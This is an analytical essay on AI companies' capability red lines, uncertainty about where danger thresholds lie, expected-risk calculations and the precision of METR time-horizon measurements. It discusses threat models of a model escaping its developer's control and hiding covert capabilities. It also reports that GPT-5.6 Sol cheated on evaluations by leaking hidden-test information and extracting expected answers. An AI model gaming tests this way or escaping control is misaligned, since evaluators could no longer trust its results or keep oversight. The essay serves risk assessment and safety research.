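# Uncertain capability thresholds and the expected risk of AI models just below a red line

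## What a red line is, and what it means not to know where danger begins

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, documents in which they promise stronger safeguards as their models improve. Most of these frameworks contain red lines, which are levels of capability beyond which the company will not proceed without those safeguards. Red lines are meant to prevent catastrophes such as attacks with biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, and the loss of human control over a misaligned AI system, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended. AI has not yet caused such a catastrophe, so nobody knows from experience how capable a model must be to cause one. A model that tests below the red line may already be capable enough.

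One of the AI company Anthropic's red lines concerns models that speed up AI research itself, because capabilities could then improve faster than anyone can prepare for them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September 2026, reported that the model was still far from able to replace the company's research staff, and that internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of development that AI could account for. The model was therefore below the line, and Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low. Seven weeks later, the company declared the threshold met in an amended prospectus for investors. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", as quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), and not on what it had observed in current models.

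The prospectus does not settle whether Opus 5.5 was safe in September, since it concerns where Anthropic's research is heading. A review of slightly older models is more helpful. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's own risk assessment of the models the company had in mid-July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but also thought it plausible that Anthropic had by then crossed its "early warning threshold". Both can be true, because a company can cross its red line while danger is still some way off. Danger can also begin before the company reaches the line.

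### Danger threshold, red line and test result

Each kind of catastrophe has its own danger threshold, which is the capability level at which a model first becomes able to cause it. This threshold is a fact about the world. A red line is a capability level that people choose, and can change, beyond which their policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt. A test result is an indirect measure of one model's capability.

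To compare the three, we need to place them on a common capability scale, which orders models from less to more able and has a unit of distance. No single scale captures every ability, since a model may be strong at programming and weak at persuasion. A convenient one is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human would take. Distances on this scale are measured in doublings, so a model with a 16-hour horizon is one doubling above a model with an 8-hour horizon and two above a model with a 4-hour horizon.

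Companies do not usually define their red lines in hours, but the arithmetic is easier if we imagine one that does. Suppose a model becomes able to escape its developer's control at a time horizon of 64 hours. The company has estimated this correctly, set its red line at 32 hours, and measured its new model at 16. If the measurement is also correct, the model is one doubling below the red line and two doublings below the level at which it could escape.

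Now suppose only the test is wrong. The company's elicitation (the prompting, tooling and training used to bring out a model's full ability in a test) was poor, and the model's true horizon is 40 hours. The model has crossed the red line without anyone noticing, though it still cannot do the harm.

Alternatively, the test is accurate and the company knows where danger begins, but the policy is flawed. Its drafters tied the red line to a related skill that develops later, which in effect puts the line at 128 hours. Today's model is harmless, but a later one with a correctly measured horizon of 100 hours will comply with the policy and be able to cause the catastrophe.

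Finally, suppose the test is accurate and the red line is exactly where the company meant to put it, one doubling below its estimate of the danger threshold. But the estimate is wrong, and danger begins at 12 hours. The model at 16 hours passes every check even though it is already past the danger threshold. Neither better testing of the model's general ability nor closer attention to the policy's wording would reveal this mistake. This kind of uncertainty, about where the danger threshold lies on the capability scale, is called location uncertainty.

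Faulty tests and misplaced red lines have both occurred in practice. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, though it believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. That month it also withdrew a red line it had come to consider too strict. The first version of its policy had required tighter safeguards once a model could replicate and adapt on its own. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company concluded that this ability, at the levels it had first considered, did not call for those safeguards, and turned the line into a checkpoint for further testing. Anthropic had changed its estimate of the danger threshold, which had presumably stayed the same.

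Confirming that danger began earlier than a company believed would be much harder. The evidence would have to be a catastrophe, or an event close enough to one that everyone could see what the model was able to do. The absence of such events is therefore weak evidence that companies have put their red lines in the right places.

### Where red lines come from

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Its announcement of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes the principle as one of "if-then" commitments, under which the company introduces stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain capability level. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic also committed to pause if it could not have adequate safeguards ready before the next level. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks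 within months.

In May 2024 the idea became an international pledge. At a summit in Seoul, the UK government announced that sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had agreed to publish their own safety frameworks. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), the companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, without adequate mitigation, "would be deemed intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised to monitor how close a model comes to breaching a threshold.

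The Seoul text allows a company to define its thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the context of use. Other industries often limit the risk itself. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the example of American aviation, where the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. They consider such limits more principled than capability thresholds, but advise AI companies to use them as a guide in setting capability thresholds and to rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions, because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable. Consistent with the second half of this advice, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reported in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that capability thresholds had become the most common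 kind. It listed how to determine when a model has crossed one among the open questions.

A drawback of capability thresholds is that readers can't tell from them how much risk a company is prepared to accept. Koessler and colleagues observed that companies seemed to focus mostly on whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and much less on how likely that harm was. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) similarly criticizes OpenAI for not explicitly linking its capability thresholds to its definition of severe harm, which was the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Most red lines are therefore best understood as attempts to mark the capabilities at which a model becomes dangerous, or a point safely short of them, without specifying how probable a catastrophe would then be.

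Even what a model can do is open to interpretation. Company frameworks often leave unclear whether a threshold refers to a model's raw capability or its capability in a particular setting, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026); a model may automate attacks on well-defended targets for an expert but not for a novice. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect that February, set the threshold for AI research at the point where a model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers interpreted this in more than one way, and Anthropic has since reworded it.

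In its February policy, Anthropic also admitted that it could not yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations would determine whether a model has passed a risk threshold, and it kept the sentence in the July 2026 version. The difficulty is in judging from test results whether a model has crossed a red line, and it would remain even if Anthropic knew exactly where danger begins.

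In its February announcement, Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity", in which its own models had clearly approached a threshold but it remained substantially unsure whether they had passed it. In biology, its example, the models passed most of the tests that Anthropic could run quickly. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing quick tests is not strong evidence that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were also ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they end.

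Later measurements of AI research were similarly inconclusive. The policy's July 2026 version refers to a doubling of the rate of AI progress. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, reports METR's estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the true figure could be on either side of two. The policy also requires that automation plausibly accounts for much of the speed-up, which takes further judgement to assess.

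### From ability to risk

A model above the danger threshold can cause the catastrophe but won't necessarily do so. For misuse, Koessler and colleagues point out that much depends on how many malicious people have access to the model, how skilled and willing they are, and how well society has prepared. For loss of control, much depends on the model's propensity, meaning how strongly it tends to take the harmful actions it is capable of. Safeguards and opportunity also matter, since a model without access to anything important can do little harm. Together, these factors determine the conditional risk, which is the probability of catastrophe given that a model is above the danger threshold.

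Anthropic's argument about misalignment in its August *Risk Report* (2026) includes the claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped its notice, and that its safeguards would probably mitigate several of the harms that might still arise. Only the claim about covert capabilities places the models below a danger threshold. The rest of the argument is about conditional risk, in case that claim is wrong. The report lists as one of its limitations that covert capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes.

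Expected risk is the probability of catastrophe after averaging over every place where the danger threshold might lie. If a model below the threshold poses no risk, and the conditional risk is the same wherever the threshold lies, the average reduces to a product:

```
expected risk = (probability that the danger threshold lies at or
                 below the model's capability) × (conditional risk)
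```

Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has already passed the danger threshold, and a 5% chance of catastrophe if it has. The expected risk is then 0.1 × 0.05, or one in two hundred, even if the model is well below the red line. Whether that counts as safe depends on what the company and everyone else stand to gain and lose, not on where the red line is.

A company can reduce either factor. Better safeguards, or good evidence of a low propensity, reduce the conditional risk. A larger buffer reduces the probability that the model has passed the danger threshold. The buffer is the distance between a model's measured capability and either the red line or the estimated danger threshold. In the imaginary company above, the model was one doubling below the red line and two below the estimated danger threshold. Anthropic's early policy required a buffer of fixed size,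 but Anthropic later dropped this requirement.

### A step or a slope

So far we have assumed that danger begins at a definite capability level. On this threshold model, risk is zero or negligible below that level and jumps once an AI system reaches it.

```
risk
 |                    +--------------------
 |                    |
 |                    |   height of the step:
 |                    |   conditional risk
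 |                    |
 +====================+-------------------->  capability
                      danger threshold
```

On the graded model, risk rises continuously with capability, with no jump.

```
risk
 |                                     . '
 |                                 . '
 |                             . '
 |                       . '
 |               . '
 +---- . ' -------------------------------->  capability
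```

The threshold model suits a catastrophe that happens only if every step in a chain succeeds. For example, an AI that can break out of its test environment but cannot then keep itself running elsewhere has not escaped. The graded model suits harm that can come about in many ways, some easier than others, or a task at which a slightly better AI succeeds slightly more often. In the graded model, every capability level carries some risk, so there is no sharp line between AIs that can cause a catastrophe and those that cannot, and setting a red line means deciding how much risk to accept.

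Evidence that capabilities improve smoothly from one model to the next does not show which of the two curves is right. Both have capability on the horizontal axis, and a developer can move along that axis in small steps and still reach a point where risk rises sharply. Smooth improvement does affect how far the next model's capabilities are likely to exceed the last one's. In 2024 Anthropic thought that capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. Its August 2026 report lists the possibility that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale" as another of its limitations. Under the threshold model, such a change could take an AI model past the danger threshold from what had looked like a safe distance.

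## How a sharp threshold becomes a smooth curve of expected risk

If danger begins at a sharp threshold, the true risk jumps at that point. But a company that doesn't know where the threshold is has to consider many possible locations. Each small gain in capability takes its model past a few more of them, so the expected risk rises gradually.

### The derivation

Let T be the danger threshold and c a model's capability. Nobody knows T, so we treat it as a random variable with cumulative distribution function F, where F(c) is the probability that T is at or below c. F(c) is close to 0 at capability levels that are almost surely harmless and approaches 1 at levels that are almost surely dangerous. Let p be the conditional risk.

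On the threshold model, the risk is p if T lies at or below c and zero if it lies above. To get the expected risk, we weight each of these by its probability:

```
expected risk at c = p × F(c) + 0 × (1 − F(c)) = p × F(c)
```

The expected risk is the product from the previous section, written as a function of capability. Its shape comes entirely from F. If a company knows exactly where T is, F jumps from 0 to 1 at that point, and the expected risk jumps with it. If the company's belief about T is spread over a wide range, F and the expected risk both rise gradually.

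The formula also gives the price of a small improvement. If capability rises from c to c + d, the expected risk rises by p × (F(c + d) − F(c)). For a small step this is roughly

```
added risk = p × f(c) × d
```

where f(c) is the density of T at c, meaning how much of the company's belief about the threshold is packed around that capability level. A step costs most where the threshold is most likely to lie. The red line appears nowhere in the formula. Crossing it changes the expected risk only if the company does something different on the other side, such as adding safeguards.

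The same reasoning works when we know the threshold but not the capability. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) models an AI system whose losses are zero below a critical value of some parameter, such as computing power or the intensity of attacks on the system, and large above it. The critical value is fixed and the parameter varies randomly. A large loss can happen only if the parameter crosses the critical value, so the probability of a large loss is at most the probability of crossing. Perrier also equates the two probabilities for very large losses. That requires losses to grow without limit as the parameter falls towards the critical value, which they don't do under the square-root rule in the paper's own example, but our argument needs only the upper bound. A real company is unsure of both its model's capability and the threshold, so what matters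 is the probability that the capability exceeds the threshold.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A company's best guess is that a model becomes able to escape its control at a time horizon of 128 hours. Its uncertainty follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) when the time horizon is measured in doublings, with a standard deviation of two doublings. It therefore thinks there is roughly a two-in-three chance that the threshold lies between 32 and 512 hours. The conditional risk p is 10%.

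A time horizon of 32 hours is two doublings below 128 hours, which is one standard deviation. A normal quantity falls at least one standard deviation below its mean 15.9% of the time, so that is the chance that a 32-hour model is already past the threshold. Multiplying this chance by 10% gives an expected risk of 1.59%. The table repeats the calculation for other time horizons, and then for a company with the same best guess but a standard deviation of half a doubling.

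| Time horizon | Expected risk, uncertainty of 2 doublings | Added by the last doubling (percentage points) | Expected risk, uncertainty of half a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 0.23% | – | practically zero |
| 16 hours | 0.67% | 0.44 | one in ten billion |
| 32 hours | 1.59% | 0.92 | 0.0003% |
| 64 hours | 3.09% | 1.50 | 0.23% |
| 128 hours | 5.00% | 1.91 | 5.00% |
| 256 hours | 6.91% | 1.91 | 9.77% |

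If the uncertain company draws its red line at 32 hours, it allows a model at 31 hours, with an expected risk of 1.53%, and forbids one at 33 hours, with an expected risk of 1.64%. The only reason to accept one of these risks and refuse the other is the convenience of having a line somewhere. A model at 16 hours, half the red line, still carries an expected risk of about one in 150.

For the better-informed company, expected risk again rises sharply. It is about one in 300,000 at 32 hours, and nearly all of the increase comes between 64 and 256 hours. This company could reasonably treat everything up to 32 hours as safe and everything from 256 hours as dangerous. The two columns differ only in what the companies know about the world. The figure of two doublings is a placeholder, and the actual width of the uncertainty depends on evidence about what catastrophes require.

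### If danger really does grow by degrees

Risk might instead rise gradually from near zero to p, rather than jump at a threshold, following a cumulative normal curve centred on T with a standard deviation of half a doubling of capability. About two thirds of the rise would then occur within half a doubling of T. The company would still be unsure of T by two doublings.

There is a shortcut for averaging over both. A gradual climb of this shape is mathematically the same as a sharp threshold at T plus a random shift, where the shift has a standard deviation of half a doubling. The effective threshold is therefore the sum of two independent normal quantities, the unknown centre and the shift. The sum is also normal, and its variance (the square of its standard deviation) is the sum of the two variances:

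```
total width = √(2² + 0.5²) = √4.25 = 2.06 doublings
```

The expected risk follows the same curve as before, but with a width of 2.06 instead of 2. It rises from 1.59% to 1.66% at 32 hours and from 0.23% to 0.26% at 8 hours. The true curve's width accounts for only one seventeenth of the total variance because the widths are squared before they are added. The variances would also add for other shapes, provided the shape of the climb doesn't depend on where its centre lies, but the result would not usually be a normal curve.

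A company deciding on one release therefore doesn't need to know whether danger begins at a threshold or grows gradually, as long as its uncertainty about the location is much wider than the slope. Even a company that knew exactly where the centre was, and knew that risk rose around it with a width of two doublings, would get the same expected risks as the uncertain company in the table. The true shape does matter over a series of releases, because it affects what a company can learn from a harmless one.

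The result weakens as the slope gets wider. If the true curve also has a width of two doublings, the expected risk at 32 hours is 2.4% instead of 1.6%, and at 8 hours it more than triples, to 0.8%. The result weakens much faster as the company learns more precisely where the danger lies. For the better-informed company, replacing the sharp threshold with a slope of half a doubling raises the expected risk at 32 hours more than seventyfold, from 0.0003% to 0.023%.

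### One unknown threshold or many different ones

Toxicologists draw the same curve for a different reason. People differ in how much of a poison they can tolerate. If each person has a sharp threshold dose, the share of the population that falls ill still rises smoothly as the dose passes more people's thresholds.

A committee of the US National Research Council proposed that the Environmental Protection Agency use this idea to estimate risks at doses too low to study directly. Crump, Chiu and Subramaniam (2009), in *Issues in Using Human Variability Distributions to Estimate Low-Dose Risk*, examined the proposal. It distinguishes three cases. Individuals may have sharp thresholds while the population's response is a straight line, individuals may have sharp thresholds while the population's response is a curve, or the response may be a straight line for individuals and population alike.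 For the curved case, the committee recommended a normal distribution of thresholds on a logarithmic scale:

```
share of people harmed at dose D = Φ((log D − μ) / σ)
```

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, μ is the logarithm of the median threshold dose, and σ is the spread. Several bodily differences contribute to the spread, such as how fast people breathe and how quickly they clear the poison. The committee added the variances of these differences, as we did above.

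This is the worked example's formula with dose in place of capability, but σ now measures real differences between people. At a dose one standard deviation below the median, about 160,000 people in every million fall ill. In the AI example, there is a 16% probability that the model is past the threshold, but it either can cause the catastrophe or can't, and everyone is in the same position. If toxicologists learned every person's exact threshold, the population curve would stay smooth, whereas if a company learned the exact danger threshold, its curve would become a step. Toxicologists can also fit a curve to data on who has fallen ill and who hasn't, but a single threshold for a global catastrophe provides no such sample.

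Thresholds do vary in AI, because a model may be able to defeat weak defences long before strong ones. Suppose a company runs its model in a hundred separate settings, whose individual thresholds scatter around 128 hours with a standard deviation of half a doubling. If harm in one setting stays there, total harm grows gradually as more settings become vulnerable. If a single escape is enough for a catastrophe, only the weakest setting matters, and among a hundred it will typically lie one and a quarter doublings below the average, at about 54 hours. The variation therefore lowers the danger threshold but blurs it only a little, and most of the blur comes from the company not knowing where the average is.

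The toxicology debate also shows that the estimated risk at the far end of the curve can depend heavily on which curve is chosen. In the committee's own example, the normal curve on the logarithmic scale gave a risk of one in 100,000 at a certain low dose. Crump and colleagues replaced it with a gamma distribution, another standard curve that agreed fairly closely over most of the range that studies can observe. At the same dose it gave a risk of one in a hundred, a thousand times higher. The researchers also fitted three kinds of curve to 198 sets of measurements of human variability. The committee's curve fitted best for only 38 of them, though the differences were mostly very small.

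Crump and colleagues also tested the argument that a normal curve is suitable because many small, independent factors influence the threshold, and sums of such factors tend towards a normal distribution. They assumed that the factors multiply (so that their logarithms add). The normal approximation was close for probabilities between 10% and 90% but poor in the lower tail. In one case with ten factors, it predicted a risk of 1 in 100 million when the true risk was 1 in 100,000.

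The worked example behaves in the same way. If we replace the normal curve with a logistic one with the same mean and standard deviation but heavier tails, the expected risk at 32 hours changes from 1.6% to 1.4%. At half an hour, eight doublings below the best guess, it changes from 0.0003% to 0.007%, a factor of 22. For a given best guess and width, the choice of curve has little effect on the figures within a few doublings of the threshold, but a claim that a much weaker model carries a one-in-a-million risk depends almost entirely on that choice. Toxicologists at least have measurements for the middle of their curve, while in AI even the middle is based on judgement.

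### Where the assumptions could fail

The derivation doesn't require F to be smooth. A company might believe that escape depends on one bottleneck, such as the ability to carry a project through a 40-hour working week without help. If it assigns 30% probability to a threshold at exactly 40 hours and spreads the other 70% as before, the expected risk jumps at 40 hours from 1.4% to 4.4%. The size of the jump is proportional to the probability assigned to that exact threshold. But a company can be confident that a bottleneck exists without being sure where it falls on the capability scale. If it is unsure by half a doubling, four fifths of the three-percentage-point increase is spread over about 1.3 doublings, so the expected risk rises steeply but doesn't jump.

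Part of the scale may also be certainly safe. If the company could rule out a threshold below 8 hours, the expected risk would be zero up to that point, 0.45% at 16 hours and 1.4% at 32. The curve would start later but otherwise look much the same. Ruling out such a threshold is hard. Months of use without a catastrophe would not be enough, because with a conditional risk of 10%, a model past the threshold would cause no catastrophe nine times out of ten. Showing that models at that level fail at a step that any escape requires would be better evidence.

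The assumption that p is constant is harder to defend. More capable models may be better at hiding what they do, in which case p rises with capability and the expected risk becomes p(c) × F(c). If p is 5% at 32 hours and 10% at 128 hours, the expected risk rises from 0.8% to 5% over that range instead of from 1.6% to 5%. The curve is steeper but still smooth. It jumps only if p changes suddenly at a known capability level, as it does when companies attach effective safeguards to a red line. If safeguards that take effect at 32 hours cut p from 10% to 5%, the expected risk drops there from 1.6% to 0.8% before climbing again.

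p may also depend on where the threshold lies, which is easier to overlook. If danger begins earlier than most people expect, society will have had less time to prepare, and a model past the threshold will be more likely to succeed. Suppose p is 20% if the threshold lies at or below 32 hours and about 8% if it lies higher. The average is still 10%, and a company that multiplied it by F would again get 1.6% for a 32-hour model. The correct figure is 3.2%, because this model is past the threshold only if the threshold lies at or below 32 hours, and in that case p is 20%. The expected risk near a red line can therefore be twice the simple product, even if both factors are correct as averages.

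The 1.6% expected risk describes a decision made with limited knowledge, not a property of the model. The 32-hour model is either past the threshold, with a risk of 10%, or short of it, with a risk of zero, and the company's uncertainty does not make it more dangerous. One could object to using the average for this reason, but the company has to decide before it finds out which case it is in. If a thousand companies made independent decisions like this with sound estimates, about 159 would have models past the threshold and about 16 would cause a catastrophe. Limits on risk in other industries also apply to estimates made in advance. Koessler and colleagues define a risk threshold as a limit on how much *estimated* risk is acceptable.

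Greater uncertainty about the threshold raises the expected risk below the best guess and lowers it above, because the guess is more likely to be wrong in either direction. At 256 hours, one doubling above the best guess, the uncertain company has an expected risk of 6.9% and the better-informed one 9.8%.

The objection has some force against treating an expected risk of 1.6% like a known risk of 1.6%. When a risk is known, there is nothing more to learn about its size. But better evidence about the threshold could show the company with the 32-hour model that it has nothing to fear, or that its risk is six times as high as it thought. Either finding might change its decision, so it should be willing to pay for that evidence.

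### Knowing that the threshold is far away

The formula for the added risk of a small step is also central to a dispute in ethics. Consequentialists judge acts by their results, and they have trouble with harms that need many contributors, since one person's contribution usually seems to make no difference. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues that in many of these cases some act triggers the harm, and no one can tell beforehand whether their own act will do so.

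His main example is a butcher who orders 25 more chickens each time he has sold 25. A customer who knows nothing about the day's sales has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering the next order. If she does, 25 more chickens suffer, so the expected harm of her purchase is 1/25 × 25, or one chicken. She doesn't need to know that the number is 25, because if the butcher reorders after every T sales, she has roughly a 1 in T chance of affecting roughly T chickens, and T cancels out. Although her purchase probably changes nothing, its expected harm is as great as if the butcher replaced each chicken individually.

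For the customer, as for a company taking a small step in capability, the expected harm is the probability that the step crosses the trigger multiplied by the size of the resulting jump in harm.

Kagan allows one exception, for a customer who knows that her purchase won't trigger an order. Suppose she has reliable information that the butcher reorders at exact multiples of 25 and that 66 other people will buy a chicken today. The butcher will order two crates whether or not she buys a chicken, so the expected harm of her purchase is zero. Kagan accepts that a consequentialist then has no objection to it, apart from indirect effects such as encouraging others, but he considers such cases rare.

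Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, thinks they are common. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and for years has sold between 14,000 and 16,000 of them. If he ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 for the next. One extra sale could therefore cause 5,000 extra shirts, and Kagan's reasoning seems to imply that each sale causes about one shirt on average. But a customer who knows Richard's business can be almost certain that sales won't come to exactly 18,001. If monthly sales followed a normal distribution around 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500 (figures that are not Budolfson's), her purchase would cause less than a ten-millionth of a shirt on average. The true tail may be fatter than that, but the average would still be far below one shirt.

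Budolfson argues that real supply chains contain similar buffers, and that their reliability matters more than their size. Even a small amount of reliable slack nearly eliminates a single buyer's influence, just as one vote will almost certainly not decide an election in which one candidate has a dependable lead. In his view, the probability of triggering an effect depends much more on the expected distance to the tipping point than on how many people are involved. Kagan's 1 in T holds only for someone who has no information about that distance.

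Both philosophers can accept the formula, but they disagree about how much people usually know. If a customer knows that the trigger is far away, her density f(c) is close to zero and her next step adds almost no risk. Budolfson's objection shows that not knowing the exact threshold doesn't mean every step towards it carries an appreciable share of the risk. In the worked example, going from 8 to 16 hours raises the risk by 0.44 percentage points for the uncertain company and by about one in ten billion for the better-informed one.

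A company at the frontier of AI is more like Kagan's customer than Budolfson's. Budolfson's customer knows the exact trigger and has years of steady sales to go by. An AI company has never seen the trigger, and its models' capabilities keep rising. Budolfson's argument does help the developer of a much weaker model that fails at even the easier steps of an escape. To use the argument at the frontier, a company would need evidence that its estimated distance from the threshold is reliable. A best guess that the threshold is several doublings away is not enough if that guess could be off by several doublings.

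Aylsworth and Pham (2020), in *Consequentialism, Collective Action, and Causal Impotence*, also reject the appeal to thresholds as a defence of consequentialism. On the other side, *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) considers how many people would have to change their behaviour together to get through Budolfson's buffers and reach the next threshold. It argues that the strongest reasons for one person not to bother are equally reasons for the whole group not to bother. For AI, the corresponding question is how many steps, by how many companies, would use up the distance that makes each step look harmless. In the worked example, each of the four doublings from 8 to 128 hours adds less than two percentage points to the expected risk, but together they raise it from 0.23% to 5%.

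## How precisely a model's own capability can be measured

The worked example assumed that the company knew its model's time horizon. In practice, the company has only a test result, which may be off by a factor of two or more. If the test result is 32 hours and the true figure is 64, the expected risk is 3.1% rather than the 1.6% the company calculated.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR publishes the most closely watched time horizons. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the method. METR has a set of 228 software tasks and recruits engineers to attempt them, typically about four times per task. The average time of the successful attempts becomes the length of the task. For 29% of the tasks METR has no valid human time, for example because too few people succeeded, and uses an expert's estimate instead. An AI model then attempts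 the tasks, usually several times each, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, METR fits a curve on which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer:

```
log(P / (1 − P)) = a − b × log₂(t)
```

Here P is the probability that the model completes a task of length t, a reflects the model's ability, and b is the rate at which success falls with length. When P is 50%, the left side is zero, so log₂(t) = a / b. The time horizon is the t that solves this equation.

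The estimate is most precise when the model passes many tasks and fails many others of similar length, but the best models now pass most of them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long. If a model passed three of the five, its true success rate on such tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%.

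Running the same five tasks again would add little information compared with adding new tasks, because a model that fails a task once will probably fail it again. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% they would expect if attempts were independent.

### The intervals in doublings

To compare an interval with a buffer, we can divide the interval's upper end by its lower end and count the doublings in the ratio. For Mythos Preview, 55 / 8.5 is about 6.5, or 2.7 doublings. On a normal curve, a 95% interval spans 3.9 standard deviations, so this interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.7 doublings.

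The table does the same for three other models. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In June, METR (2026) published three results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The results differ only in how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat.

| Model | Estimate | 95% interval | Width in doublings | Equivalent standard deviation |
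|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2.7 hours | 1.25–5.8 hours | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating attempts discarded | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours | 9.8 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counts as success | over 270 hours | – | – | – |

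A buffer only has to cover underestimates of capability, since the danger is that the model is more capable than it looks. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the interval extends 1.1 doublings above and below the estimate. For Opus 4.6, it extends 2.5 doublings above the estimate and 1.2 below. The upper end is harder to establish because the task set has too few tasks that are long enough for a strong model to fail, as Lee (2026) also reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. A buffer of one doubling would not reach the upper end of any of these intervals. A symmetric bell curve also understates the chance that a recent model is far more capable than estimated.

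Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the times humans need for the long tasks are more often guesses. In January she forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, and by early March she thought her software engineering forecasts were much too conservative. But she did not take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally.

Other test sets have the same problem. *Think Fast* measures how long a task a model can complete without writing out its reasoning. This ability matters because people who monitor a model's written reasoning would not see it being used. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates this task length at between 8 minutes and an hour for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a range of 2.9 doublings, and explains that the model is close to the top of what the tasks can measure.

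METR has since added harder tasks. The full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks include some that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended work. Longer tasks raise the ceiling, but few people will spend weeks on a task just so that it can be timed, so estimates of how long these tasks take are likely to be rougher.

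### When the model cheats

METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In some tasks, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

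METR normally marks attempts that used a shortcut as failures, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours. This probably understates the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks legitimately if it had found no shortcut. Counting the attempts as successes gives over 270 hours, but credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding them removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval spans almost ten doublings.

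The lowest and highest estimates are 4.6 doublings apart. For the uncertain company in the worked example, whose best guess for the danger threshold was 128 hours, the expected risk would be 0.4% at 11.3 hours, 3.4% at 71 hours and 7.0% at 270 hours. The rule for scoring tests therefore changes the expected risk by a factor of more than 17.

The best rule for a safety decision depends on the catastrophe being considered. If the concern is that AI will automate research, answers copied from a hidden file don't show progress toward that. But finding and exploiting flaws in its environment is part of what would make a model dangerous if it tried to escape, so marking this as failure hides evidence of the ability in question. METR did not regard any of the three figures as robust. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and other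 benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

### Errors that all models share

METR judged GPT-5.6 Sol relative to other models. Such comparisons are often more reliable than estimates of absolute capability, because measurements made with the same set of tasks share many errors.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the results rest on a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. If METR's engineers were unusually slow, every task would look longer than it is for a typical professional, and every model's horizon would be too high by the same factor. Such an error would be a serious problem for judging whether a model can do a week's work, but a lesser one for judging whether it can do more than the previous model.

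ErnestScribbler (2026) estimated how much these errors matter in a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. Including the ordinary uncertainty in human times widened the intervals by only 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or 1.2 doublings. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, about half a doubling. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

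The arithmetic is simple if we work in doublings:

```
measured A = true A + shared error + A's own error
measured B = true B + shared error + B's own error

measured A − measured B = (true A − true B) + (A's own error − B's own error)
```

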